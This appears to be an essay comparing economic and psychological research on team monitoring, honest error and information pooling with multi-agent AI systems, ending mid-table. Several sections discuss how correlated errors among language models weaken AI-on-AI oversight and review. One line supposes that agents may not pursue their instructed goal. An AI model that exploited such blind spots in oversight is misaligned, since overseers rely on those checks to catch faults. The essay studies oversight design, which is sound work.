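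## Checking joint work when nobody is shirking

Firms pay supervisors partly because some people work less when nobody is watching, and partly because people who try hard still make mistakes. A common goal should end the slacking, but it doesn't prevent honest mistakes like those of the coding agents that overwrote each other's files without noticing.

### Slacking

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz explained why joint work tempts people to slack. Suppose two men lift heavy cargo onto a truck together. Their employer can measure how much they load in a day, but that doesn't show how hard each man lifted. Alchian and Demsetz called finding this out "metering". A man who eases off gets all the benefit of resting but shares the lost output with his partner. Their solution was a supervisor who keeps whatever money is left after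 paying everyone else, and so has a reason to watch the lifting carefully.

Holmstrom (1982) showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that a team can't replace a supervisor just by dividing its money cleverly. If the team can observe only its total output and always shares out exactly what it earns, no division of the money makes the best level of effort a Nash equilibrium.

For example, suppose n mechanics share a workshop's takings equally. A mechanic who supplies effort e adds e to the takings, but finds the effort as unpleasant as losing e²/2. At that level, a little more effort adds 1 per unit to the takings and is as unpleasant as losing e per unit, so the group does best if everyone works until e = 1. But each mechanic receives only 1/n of the extra takings, and so stops at e = 1/n.

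| Number of mechanics | Effort each supplies | Takings minus the cost of effort | The same if everyone supplied e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 5 |

However many mechanics join, their total gain never reaches 1.

Border's lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) explain why unequal shares don't solve the problem either. At the best level of effort, a mechanic who brings in $1 less saves effort worth about $1 to him, so his pay must fall by at least $1 to stop him. Nobody knows who slacked, so everyone's pay must fall by $1. In a team of five, total pay would have to fall by $5 when takings fall by $1, which is impossible if the team always pays out exactly what it takes in.

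The theorem doesn't apply if a team is willing to give up money. In Border's example, each member gets a fixed bonus only if output reaches the best level. Five mechanics who each supply effort e = 1 take in 5 together. Each could receive a bonus of 0.9 for effort that costs 0.5, and would lose the whole bonus by slacking. Somebody outside the team has to keep the money that the mechanics don't get. Holmstrom concluded that firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers have an advantage over partnerships.

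These bonuses also punish honest mistakes. If each of the five mechanics has a 5% chance each day of a slip that makes the team miss its target, all five lose their bonuses on 23% of days, even if nobody slacks.

If every mechanic cared about the total gain, each would supply e = 1 without bonuses or a supervisor, however they divided the money. In a team of ten, the gain would rise from 0.95 to 5. This strongly supports Dai's expectation that shared values will remove the costs of monitoring, but only for the monitoring that makes people try, since a mechanic who is trying as hard as possible can still fit the wrong brake pads.

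### A second opinion

The obvious way to catch mistakes in someone's work is to have someone else review it. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways to organize such reviews in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both reviewers approve it. In what they call a polyarchy, either reviewer can accept a project alone. The reviewers make errors, so they can approve a bad project without having any motive to do so.

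Suppose each reviewer passes 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and reviewers make errors independently. The last column of the table shows the net gain from 50 good and 50 bad projects if each good project that goes ahead gains 1 and each bad one that goes ahead loses 1.

| | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% | 25 |
| Both of two must approve | 64% | 9% | 27.5 |
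| Either of two can approve | 96% | 51% | 22.5 |
| Two of three must approve | 90% | 22% | 34 |

A company with two reviewers must choose between rejecting more good projects and accepting more bad ones. Which is better depends on the projects. If 75 out of 100 are good, the company gains about 59 when either reviewer can approve a project, compared with 53 with one reviewer and 46 when both must approve. A majority vote among three reviewers makes both kinds of error less common, but the company has to pay for more reviews.

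Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, suspects that requiring many approvals is especially harmful to unfamiliar ideas. When photocopying first became feasible, almost every major office equipment company failed to see a promising market in it. Xerox was an exception. If one company had controlled the industry, one mistaken rejection could have held the technology back.

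All these companies presumably wanted to make money, so their errors did not come from a lack of effort. A company whose staff shared one goal would still have to decide how many people should check a project and how many of them should have a veto. Dai claims that an aligned company can copy the market. It could do so here by letting several divisions judge the same idea separately, but that helps only if their judgements differ.

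### Copies that make the same mistakes

Exact copies of an AI reason identically, which lets them pull the same lever but also makes them reach the same verdict on a project. Two copies therefore accept 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, just as one copy would, whether both must approve or either can.

Partly correlated errors are also a serious problem. Suppose all the reviewers share one judgement half the time and judge independently the other half. Two reviewers who must both approve will accept 72% of good projects and 19.5% of bad ones, so the second reviewer has half the effect of an independent one. Adding more reviewers soon stops helping. Even a million of them, deciding by majority vote, would reject 10% of good projects and accept 15% of bad ones, whereas a million independent reviewers would almost never be wrong.

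Different AI models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture tended to make more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

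The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often one model would miss another's mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring this by using models as judges. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. The paper also found that more capable models' mistakes were more alike. If that trend has continued, a company can't count on independent reviews by buying models from two developers, although this should still be better than asking the same model twice.

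Talking can make reviewers' errors more alike. Sah warns that people who communicate may contaminate each other's judgement. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe a similar danger, conformity bias, in which AI agents within one organisation may reinforce each other's errors until they reach a false consensus. They also warn of "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models all fail on the same input. Their report is a guide to analysing such risks, so it is better evidence that these failures are plausible than that they are frequent.

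This is a problem for Dai's suggestion that copies can simply ask each other for whatever they need. A copy that doesn't know the price of a car should ask one that does, but two copies checking whether the price is right should probably write down their verdicts before they talk. A well-run group of AIs could do both, but it would need to know whether a task calls for sharing information or checking independently.

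Correlated errors matter even more if one AI runs a whole economy. Sah compares political leaders to investment managers who each control part of a country's wealth. Suppose every manager has a 10% chance of losing everything they manage. If one manager controls all the wealth, the country has a 10% chance of losing it all. Ten independent managers also lose 10% of the wealth on average, but the chance that they lose all of it is one in ten billion. If the ten managers are copies that make the same mistakes, that chance is 10% again.

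Sah therefore expects centralised societies to do very well or very badly more often than less centralised ones. He points out that most developing countries after the Second World War had highly centralised governments, and that a few, such as Singapore and South Korea, did extremely well while most did poorly. This fits his argument, but those governments also differed in what they wanted, so we can't tell from this pattern how much of the difference in outcomes was due to honest error.

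### Losing the message between layers

Checking also depends on accurate reports from the people who do the work. In 1967, Williamson argued that firms are limited because some of each instruction or report gets lost or distorted when it passes from one level of a company to the next. He called the result control loss, and wrote that it would exist "even if the objectives are perfectly consonant" with those of superiors. His Nobel lecture instead blamed the limits of firms on promises that people can't enforce. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes the 1967 explanation at length.

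Suppose each hand-off preserves 90% of what the person above intended, and nobody recovers the rest. After five hand-offs, 59% (0.9⁵) of the original intention remains. A company in which each manager supervises ten people needs six levels, and so five hand-offs, to direct 100,000 workers. Adding another level would allow ten times as many workers but only nine times as much useful output. Total wages would therefore rise faster than output, and at some point growing would no longer be profitable.

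The company could have fewer levels if each manager supervised more people. With 50 people per manager, it would need only about three hand-offs, and 73% of the intention would survive. But managers would have less time for each person. If this reduced the accuracy of each hand-off from 90% to 84%, the share that survives would fall back to 59%.

Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one, each person redrew the previous person's sketch, and after 18 drawings an owl had become a recognisable cat. People often believed they had passed on everything important.

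A company doesn't have to work like this, because the chief executive can send the same written order to everyone, and AIs can copy a file any number of times without changing it. Williamson's figures would then be far too pessimistic about outgoing instructions. Reports to the chief executive are harder to handle, because one person can't read everything that 100,000 workers write. Williamson argued that as a company grows, a busy executive can learn about the new parts only by giving up some detail about the old ones. Perfect copying doesn't help with this, although an AI that reads much faster than a person would have to give up less.

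Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further, arguing that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even if nothing around it changes. By "uncontrollable" they mean that so little accurate information reaches the person in charge that they can't work out what has gone wrong. They support the claim with a computer simulation, which shows what follows from their assumptions but not how soon a real company would reach that point. Still, the difficulty they identify is real, because a boss who suspects that reports are unreliable may have nothing else to check them against.

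### Passing hard problems upward

Some companies reduce the need for long reports by letting workers deal with most problems themselves. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano 2000) describes a hierarchy in which workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the others to specialists, so the company doesn't have to train every worker for faults that come up once a year. Demsetz summed up the idea as "Direction substitutes for education" (quoted in Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's 2014 survey, *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*).

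An expert can reuse the same knowledge, but Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg point out that the expert's time limits how often. Suppose each mechanic sees ten cars a day, can repair eight, and asks an expert about the other two. If each question takes half an hour, an expert who works eight hours can answer 16 questions and support eight mechanics. The expert could support 16 mechanics if each question took 15 minutes, or if each mechanic learned enough to ask only one question a day.

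This works only if mechanics know when to ask. Suppose 5% of the repairs they make without help are wrong. Eight mechanics make 64 such repairs a day, so about three cars leave with an unnoticed fault. If checking a repair takes ten minutes, checking all 64 would take nearly 11 hours, and the expert already spends the whole day answering questions. The company would need two more experts to find about three mistakes a day, even if every mechanic wants to do the job properly.

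Garicano's limit is weaker for AIs, because a company with enough computers can run a thousand copies of one expert model. If those copies were cheap enough, the best model could handle every case. But a company that uses a cheap model for routine work and an expensive one for hard cases has the same problem as the workshop. The cheap model must detect when a case is too hard for it, and checking all its work with the expensive model would use up most of the savings.

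### Whose part was wrong

Even when everyone can see that a job has failed, they may not know which part to correct, which is the credit assignment problem mentioned earlier. Suppose five agents each write one part of a report, each part independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, and one wrong part spoils the whole. The report then fails 23% of the time. After a failure, the chance that any particular agent made a mistake is only 22%, so the failure alone is weak evidence about whom to correct.

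Poor performance by one agent is also hard to detect from the team's results. If one agent starts making mistakes 10% of the time instead of 5%, the report's failure rate rises from 23% to 27%. A manager who looked only at whether reports succeeded would need more than 800 of them to have a good chance of noticing the change, and still wouldn't know which agent was responsible.

A common goal helps because everyone will keep honest records and nobody will try to shift the blame. But an agent that made a mistake in good faith will record it as correct work, so someone still has to read the records and find the error.

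*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could tell which agent had caused a failure and at which step. It used records of failed jobs from 127 systems of AI agents, in which people had marked the correct answers. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. These models are now old, and newer ones may do much better. But the agents had no reason to hide what they did, so the results suggest that honest mistakes can be hard to trace even with a full record.

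AI teams could check each agent's part more reliably by saving their work, replacing one part with a new version, and running the rest again. Checking a team of five agents this way takes five reruns, while a human company can rarely repeat a project even once. But a rerun may go differently by chance, and the new part may contain the same mistake if a copy of the same model wrote it.

Sometimes no single part is wrong. In the earlier example of the lamp that fell over, either a lighter shade or a heavier base would have kept it upright, so we can't tell from the replacement test which team should have done something different. The fault was in how the parts fitted together, and the company needs somebody to be responsible for that.

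### When a test can replace a reviewer

Some work can be checked automatically. A programmer can write a test that runs software and compares the result with the right answer, and a proof checker can go through a formal proof line by line. These checks are easy to repeat, and their results don't depend on who did the work. If a model did the work, they are also much less likely than a second copy of that model to miss the same errors.

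Suppose tests catch 90% of bad changes to a program and never reject a good one, and a reviewer like those described above then judges whatever passes. If the tests and the reviewer err independently, 3% of bad changes and 80% of good ones get through. Requiring approval from two independent reviewers instead, without tests, lets through 9% of bad changes and 64% of good ones. Good tests can therefore replace a lot of oversight, which should make a big difference in AI teams that write software.

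However, if the reviewer misses exactly the same faults as the tests, 10% of bad changes get through. This could easily happen if one model writes the program, the tests and the review. For example, a model that misreads a request for a monthly report as covering only weekdays may write a program that leaves out weekends and a test that confirms this, so the faulty program passes. Somebody with a separate understanding of the request has to check the test.

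Tests of the whole program also do not solve the credit assignment problem. In the coding experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues, a failed test showed that something was wrong but not which agent's edit had caused it. Testing each part separately makes faults easier to locate, but it can miss faults in how the parts fit together.

Much important work can't be tested. A company can't check a ten-year research plan against the right answer, and nobody can detect waste from the accounts of the battery division in the earlier example. Other checks are possible in principle but come too late, such as giving a new AI system control of a power grid to find out whether it is safe.

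Reid and colleagues suggest combining several imperfect kinds of evidence in such cases. An organisation might first test the system in simulations, then have people try to make it fail, and then use it where mistakes would do little harm. Each stage carries a little more risk than the last. This is sensible, but it takes time and works best when small failures come before large ones. If similar agents share a fault that appears only in a rare situation, they could all pass every stage and still fail together.

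## What experiments and accidents show about human groups with a common aim

Psychologists use the term process loss for the gap between what a group's members could achieve and what the group achieves. Part of the gap comes from members' motives, as when a worker eases off because nobody will notice, and part comes from difficulty coordinating their work. Dai and Hanson disagree about the size of each part, and a few experiments have measured the two parts separately.

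### Pulling ropes and shouting

In the 1880s Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, measured how hard men pulled on a rope. One man alone averaged 63 kg. Three together pulled 160 kg, or 85% of their combined individual strength, and eight pulled 248 kg, or only 49%. Psychologists long knew these results only from a short German summary, until Kravitz and Martin (1986) went back to the original article in *Ringelmann rediscovered*. Ringelmann thought the men lost strength mainly through poor coordination, although he knew that motivation could matter too.

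The psychologist Ivan Steiner noticed that the loss in Ringelmann's figures grows with the number of pairs in the group, which fits this explanation. Two men make one pair, three make three and eight make 28. Each pair reduces the group's total pull by about 0.15 of one man's pull, as if every man had to match his timing and direction to every other man's. The pattern can't hold for much larger groups, because it implies that 15 men would not pull at all.

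Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974) tested the explanation in *The Ringelmann Effect*. They first had 17 groups of six male students pull a rope, in a frame that kept it taut and stopped the men's feet from slipping. They then tested 36 more men one at a time. Each man wore a blindfold and stood at the front of the rope, with up to five of the researchers' helpers behind him. The helpers swayed the rope and grunted but did not pull. Since only he was pulling, any drop in his pull came from reduced effort rather than poor coordination.

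Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979) ran a similar experiment with shouting in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*. They blindfolded 36 men and played them a recording of a shouting crowd through headphones. On some trials, a man shouted alone while believing that one or five others were shouting too. The table gives each result as a percentage of what the men managed when they knew they were alone.

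| | Real group | Sham group | Loss from reduced effort | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pulling a rope | 82% | 85% | 15 points | 3 points |
| Six pulling a rope | 78% | 86% | 14 points | 8 points |
| Two shouting | 66% | 82% | 18 points | 16 points |
| Six shouting | 36% | 74% | 26 points | 38 points |

Reduced effort explains most of the loss in rope pulling and about half of it in shouting. If nobody had eased off, six men would have pulled at roughly 91% of their combined strength instead of 78%, and shouted at 49% instead of 36%.

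Neither split would carry over to an office. Ingham and colleagues had built their frame to prevent slipping and pulling at bad angles, so their groups could lose little force to poor coordination. Some of the remaining loss in shouting comes from sound waves partly cancelling each other out. Latane and colleagues pointed out that the men in the rope experiment had a bigger audience when they pulled alone, which may have made them pull harder. But the loss of effort itself seems well supported. According to a review by the psychologist Shepperd, later researchers who controlled for coordination found losses in other physical tasks too.

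Latane and colleagues suggest that people ease off partly because nobody can give them credit or blame for their own share, like the mechanics who share their workshop's takings. They mention the Israeli kibbutz, a farming commune where members work for the group, as a sign that groups don't always ease off. In 1963, kibbutz cows gave 21% more milk than other Israeli cows. Soviet collective farms did much worse, while the small private plots that peasants farmed for themselves did well. This suggests that commitment to a group can overcome loafing, but the farms also differed in equipment, crops and government, so it's hard to say how much commitment contributed.

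### Facts that nobody mentions

Many groups have to decide what to do using facts that only some members know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad.

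In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, with a different two for each member. In some of these groups, the descriptions made B look best. In the rest, they favoured B for two members and C for the other two. The four members always had all the facts between them, and the researchers had warned them that the others might know things they didn't. In such a task, called a hidden profile, the facts that everyone has point to the wrong answer, and people can find the right one only if they share what they alone know.

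| What the members read | Members who preferred A beforehand | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 83% |
| Part, favouring B | 25% | 24% |
| Part, with members split between B and C | 21% | 12% |

Discussion did not correct the students' first impressions. Only seven of the 38 groups with divided information chose A, and all seven included at least two members who had liked A from the start. Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement between supporters of B and C to bring out more facts, but it didn't help. After the discussion, students in these groups remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all already read, but no more of the bad ones.

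One explanation is probability. If each student has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that only one student knows comes up 30% of the time, while a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time. People also tend to argue for the candidate they already prefer. Other researchers have suggested that a fact seems more reliable when somebody else confirms it, which can happen only if somebody else knows it. Groups may also spend their time comparing votes instead of facts.

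Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) showed in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* that people can fail even without a discussion, the cause given in all these explanations. They divided the facts about three candidates for a professorship into three lists, each of which made the wrong candidate look best, and promised cinema vouchers to students who found the right one. Of the students who read all three lists before choosing, 78% succeeded, compared with 25% of those who read one list, stated a preference and then read the other two. The latter students also had all the facts, but tended to stick with their first choice. When three students each read one list and then met to decide, just one group in 15 chose correctly.

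Faulmüller and colleagues used the 25% figure to estimate how groups would do if they exchanged every fact perfectly. They estimated that 58% of groups would succeed if one member with the right answer could always persuade the others, but only 16% would if the groups took a majority vote. These figures are rough because each condition had only 15 to 18 individuals or groups. But they suggest that telling people to share more is not enough if everyone has already made up their mind.

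Nobody in these experiments had an obvious reason to hide anything, and the vouchers gave the students a common aim, so the results are good evidence that people can lose a great deal through poor handling of information alone. AIs might not lose as much, because the students who read everything first did well, and a group of AIs could put all its facts in one document before any of them formed a view. The next section covers the hidden-profile tests of language models that Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) describe in *Consilience*.

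The original result has held up. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies with more than 3,000 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. They did no better face to face than through a computer, but they did better when they discussed more of the facts that only one member knew. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) also found that groups talked more about shared facts, but that only the amount of discussion of unshared facts affected the quality of their decisions.

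These studies can't show how often real groups make this mistake, because researchers designed the tasks so that the shared facts would mislead. If the shared facts favor the best candidate, a group can ignore the other facts and still choose correctly.

### Doubting everyone else

Groups can also fail when they have nothing to tell each other. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) had groups of 14 to 16 students play a game for money. In each of ten rounds, every student secretly chose a number from 1 to 7, which we can think of as their effort. Each then received, in dollars,

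0.60 + 0.20 × (the lowest number anyone chose) − 0.10 × (their own number)

Each student got $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 got $0.10. Any number is a Nash equilibrium if everyone chooses it, but all the students were better off at 7.

In the first round, about a third of the students chose 7 and hardly anyone chose 1. But earnings depended on the lowest number chosen in the group, and students who had chosen higher numbers lowered them once they saw the result. By the tenth round, nearly three-quarters were choosing 1. Students who played in pairs and kept the same partner did much better, and most of them settled on 7.

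Group size matters because one cautious person is enough to spoil the result. Suppose each of 15 students can choose only 1 or 7. Choosing 7 is worthwhile if the other 14 are more likely than not to all choose 7. Even if each of them does so 95% of the time, all 14 do so only 49% of the time. In a pair, a student needs to be only a little more than 50% sure that the partner will choose 7.

The students didn't fully share the same preferences, since each paid for their own effort. If each had cared about the total for all 15, choosing 7 would have been worthwhile even with a one-in-thirty chance that everyone else would too. Each student would then have needed to be only about 78% sure of each of the others, instead of 95%. A common goal would have helped a lot, but a group that began with enough doubt could still have stayed at low effort. The students also couldn't talk, so the experiment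 is weak evidence about teams whose members can communicate.

### Teams with private languages

Roberto Weber and Colin Camerer instead studied people who could talk to each other but had learned different ways of doing so. In their 2003 article *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, they paired students into small "firms" and gave both members the same 16 photographs of offices. One member, the manager, had to describe eight of them so that the other could pick them out in the right order. Faster pairs earned more.

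At first this took about four minutes, because the photographs were similar and the manager had to describe them at length. Over 20 rounds the pairs developed a shorthand that identified a photograph in a word or two, and their time fell to under a minute. Weber and Camerer then merged the firms, so a manager also had to direct an employee from the other firm. The newcomer didn't know the shorthand, and the merged firms were slower than the separate ones had been.

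Some of the delay may have come from having two employees to direct. Still, everyone earned more by being quick, so conflicting aims can't explain much of it. The experiment also illustrates the model by Crémer and colleagues, in which a code that suits one unit makes working with another unit harder.

The students overestimated how well the merged firms would do, and afterwards they tended to blame the people from the other firm rather than the difference in language. So even people inside an organisation may mistake a communication problem for incompetence or lack of effort, and their accounts of what went wrong may overstate the importance of motives.

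### Strangers and colleagues

Most of the people in these experiments had just met, and they worked together only briefly. Ingham and colleagues thought that an established team, such as a rowing crew, would probably coordinate better than their students did, and wondered whether its members would also try harder.

People who know each other may also be better at sharing facts. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a set of clues and asked them to identify the right suspect. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups with at least two members who knew each other did better when some of the crucial clues were known to only one person. These groups pooled what they knew, while strangers tended just to add up their opinions. The hidden-profile experiments may therefore exaggerate how badly a team of colleagues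 would do.

Large organisations have other disadvantages, however. An employee of a company with 100,000 people can't know most of the others, and shorthand that speeds up work in one department can confuse another. Laboratory experiments with groups of 2 to 16 people can't show which effect is larger. Accidents in real organisations give some idea of how small misunderstandings can grow, but investigators seldom study the many projects where people noticed the mistake in time.

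### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 and lost it in September 1999 as it reached Mars. That November, the investigation board traced the loss to a file about the spacecraft's thrusters. Software from Lockheed Martin, which built the spacecraft, gave the thrusters' effect in pound-seconds, but the navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory expected newton-seconds, as the project's specification required. One pound-second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated the effect of each firing by that factor.

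Each firing changed the spacecraft's path only slightly, but the errors added up over nine months. The navigators had planned for the spacecraft to pass about 226 km above the surface. It came within about 57 km, and the board thought 80 km was the lowest altitude it could survive.

The two teams had several chances to find the mistake. Formatting errors kept the navigators from using the files for the first four months. Once they could use them, they soon noticed a discrepancy, but they raised it in informal emails instead of the project's formal system for reporting problems. The board also found that the navigation team was understaffed, did not know the spacecraft well enough, and had too little contact with the engineers who did. Nobody had properly tested the software that produced the files.

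NASA and Lockheed Martin had some different interests, such as money, but both wanted the spacecraft to reach its orbit, and neither gained anything from using the wrong unit. People who cared more might have followed up the emails sooner, but a programmer could care a great deal and still not know that the number was wrong. The missing test would have revealed the error. This is about as clear a case of honest error as a real organisation is likely to provide, and it would have been fairly easy to prevent.

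### Intelligence before September 11

Motives are much harder to rule out as a cause of the failure to stop the attacks of September 11, 2001, which Wentworth uses as an example of an information problem. According to *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), the CIA learned in January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had a US visa. In March it learned that his associate Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody put either man on the government's watchlist until late August 2001. Less than three weeks later, both helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

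When the FBI finally began looking for Mihdhar, a criminal investigator in New York asked to join the search. A colleague told him he couldn't, because of rules that separated intelligence work from criminal cases. The Commission concluded that the people involved were confused about what the rules allowed. They may all have wanted to find him but misunderstood how they could work together.

But the Commission also found that agencies could punish people for revealing secrets and seldom rewarded them for sharing. Garicano and Rayo likewise see an incentive problem in how the FBI organised its work. If every official had cared only about preventing attacks, nobody would have withheld a report to protect a career or an agency's standing. Officials might still have withheld some reports to protect a source, since a leak could have helped al-Qaeda.

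Investigators failed to connect other facts for reasons that have less to do with rivalry. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned headquarters and the New York office that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August, agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an extremist who had aroused suspicion at a flight school there, but they had not seen the warning. Somebody at headquarters or in New York would have had to pick it out from a great many other reports and realise that Minneapolis needed it. That is much harder to do before an attack than after one, even for people whose only aim is to prevent it.

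## How well teams of AI agents share information and work together

Researchers can rarely isolate the effect of a common goal in human groups, because members also care about pay, rest and reputation. They can give several AI agents a shared task and no reason to want each other to fail. The agents may not pursue exactly the goal in their instructions, but careers and office rivalries can't explain their mistakes. Researchers can also run the same model alone on the same task to measure how much a team loses by dividing the work.

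### Pooling scattered facts

In one such test, four agents must decide where to send people in an emergency. All four know that a bridge leads to West City and a tunnel to East Town, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one fact the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fire is blocking the truck. North Hill looks like a poor choice based on the shared facts alone, but it is the best one when all the facts are combined.

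This is a hidden profile, like those that have misled many human groups. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks, and ran 15 language models on each task ten times. Groups that had to pool the facts by talking chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts.

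Discussion helped most groups. Before it, no model's agents were right more than 22% of the time. Afterward, groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents did best, at 67.1%, compared with 98.1% for a single Gemini agent given all the facts. Groups of GPT-5 Nano agents gained nothing from discussion.

The 30.1% can't be used to predict how often a real team would go wrong. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that it usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when given only one agent's share. They also didn't tell the agents that others might know something different, which the designer of a real team could easily do.

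Li and colleagues also tested people on three of the tasks. Discussion raised the human groups' accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts. So people solved the tasks less often than GPT-4.1 when given all the facts, but they were better at pooling what they knew. Discussion closed about half the gap between their initial accuracy and their accuracy with all the facts, but less than a third of the same gap for GPT-4.1.

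Larger groups did worse. Groups of three GPT-4.1 agents were right 51.4% of the time after talking, groups of four 32.1%, and groups of seven 2.3%. The exact figures mean little, because each size except four had only five to seven tasks, and the tasks differed between sizes. But the trend is plausible, since a group of seven has more private facts to share, and the facts that all its members already know still favor the wrong answer.

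Some simple changes made a large difference. The table shows the results on 18 of the tasks.

| What the researchers changed | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarised each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchanged key facts and objections for two rounds, then weighed the evidence and voted | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent disclosed all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

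The last row is good evidence for Dai's view. Once the facts were shared, the agents had little trouble using them, so a group with one goal and a rule that everyone shares everything would have lost very little. But the researchers had to impose that rule. On the three tasks they used for smaller experiments, merely asking GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised their accuracy from 23.3% to 46.7%. Telling one agent in four to argue with the rest raised it to 49.2%, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%.

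Babu and colleagues used a separate program to run discussions between agents. After each message, every agent states how likely it thinks each answer is. The program then picks a request, such as challenging the leading answer, explaining a disagreement or producing a new fact. It asks the agent that disagrees most with the group to challenge the leading answer, and the agent that has spoken least to produce new facts. On 12 models, this worked better than fixed turns or open discussion, and it sometimes beat groups in which every agent had all the facts. This suggests that the way some groups talk makes them less accurate, even when no agent lacks information.

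The method also adds work, because the system tries out every possible request and compares the results before choosing each one. It therefore generates several messages for every message it keeps. The agents' common goal does not reduce this coordination work.

### What a message has to contain

Each agent in HiddenBench held only a few facts, so it could easily share them all. An agent that has read thousands of pages has to leave things out, and it may omit what its partner needs.

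Suppose one agent knows which of two equally common types of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. If each agent reports the probability that the order and the delivery match, both will truthfully answer 50%, whatever they have seen, and they will learn nothing from each other. If they name the connectors instead, they will know whether the order and the delivery match.

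The example comes from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), which also reports a harder version in which the agents compared connector, capacity and temperature. The best formula for combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When the agents passed on the specifications instead of probabilities, two versions of Qwen 3.5 got all 60 right.

Probabilities work well when the agents have independent evidence about the same thing. Suppose two sensors are each right 70% of the time, a fault is as likely as not, and both sensors report one. The chance of a fault is then

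0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84%

and nobody needs to see the sensors' readings to work this out. So a company could let its agents exchange estimates on some questions but not on others, and it would have to know which were which. Many AI teams settle questions by a vote, which conveys even less than a probability.

Asking questions, as Dai expects copies to do, can greatly reduce how much information agents need to send. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent knows an error code, and a second has a manual with a yes-or-no answer for each possible code. If the manual covers 1,024 codes and the second agent doesn't know which one matters, it must send 1,024 bits to be sure of including the right answer. If the first agent sends the code first, the question takes ten bits and the answer takes one.

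The researchers then limited messages to 64 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. With manuals of 16 or 64 codes, both Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly when the manual's holder saw the question before writing the message, but only 74 when it did not. Writing the manual more compactly removed the difference, because the whole manual then fitted into the message.

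Even with the whole manual, the larger Qwen model sometimes made mistakes. With 1,024 codes in compact form, it found the right answer in 22 of 25 cases, compared with 25 of 25 when it asked first. It also got all 25 right when the researchers gave it eight times as much room to reason. The mistakes came from too little computing power, so this kind of loss would matter less if computing were cheaper.

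A smaller model, Gemma 4, did not pass on the error code in 32 of 50 cases, and so did slightly worse with questions than without them. That looks like a lack of skill, which better training could fix. A harder problem is that an agent can ask only about information it suspects another agent has. The agent with the error code had a reason to ask for the manual, but the agents in the emergency had no reason to ask about a dam.

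### Facts that everyone has seen

A fact that reaches the whole group may still have no effect on its decision. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 debates in which a group of AI agents talked for more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. The questions covered medicine, finance, ethics, programming and general knowledge. The table shows some of the faults in these debates, and a single debate could contain several.

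| Fault | Failed debates |
|---|---|
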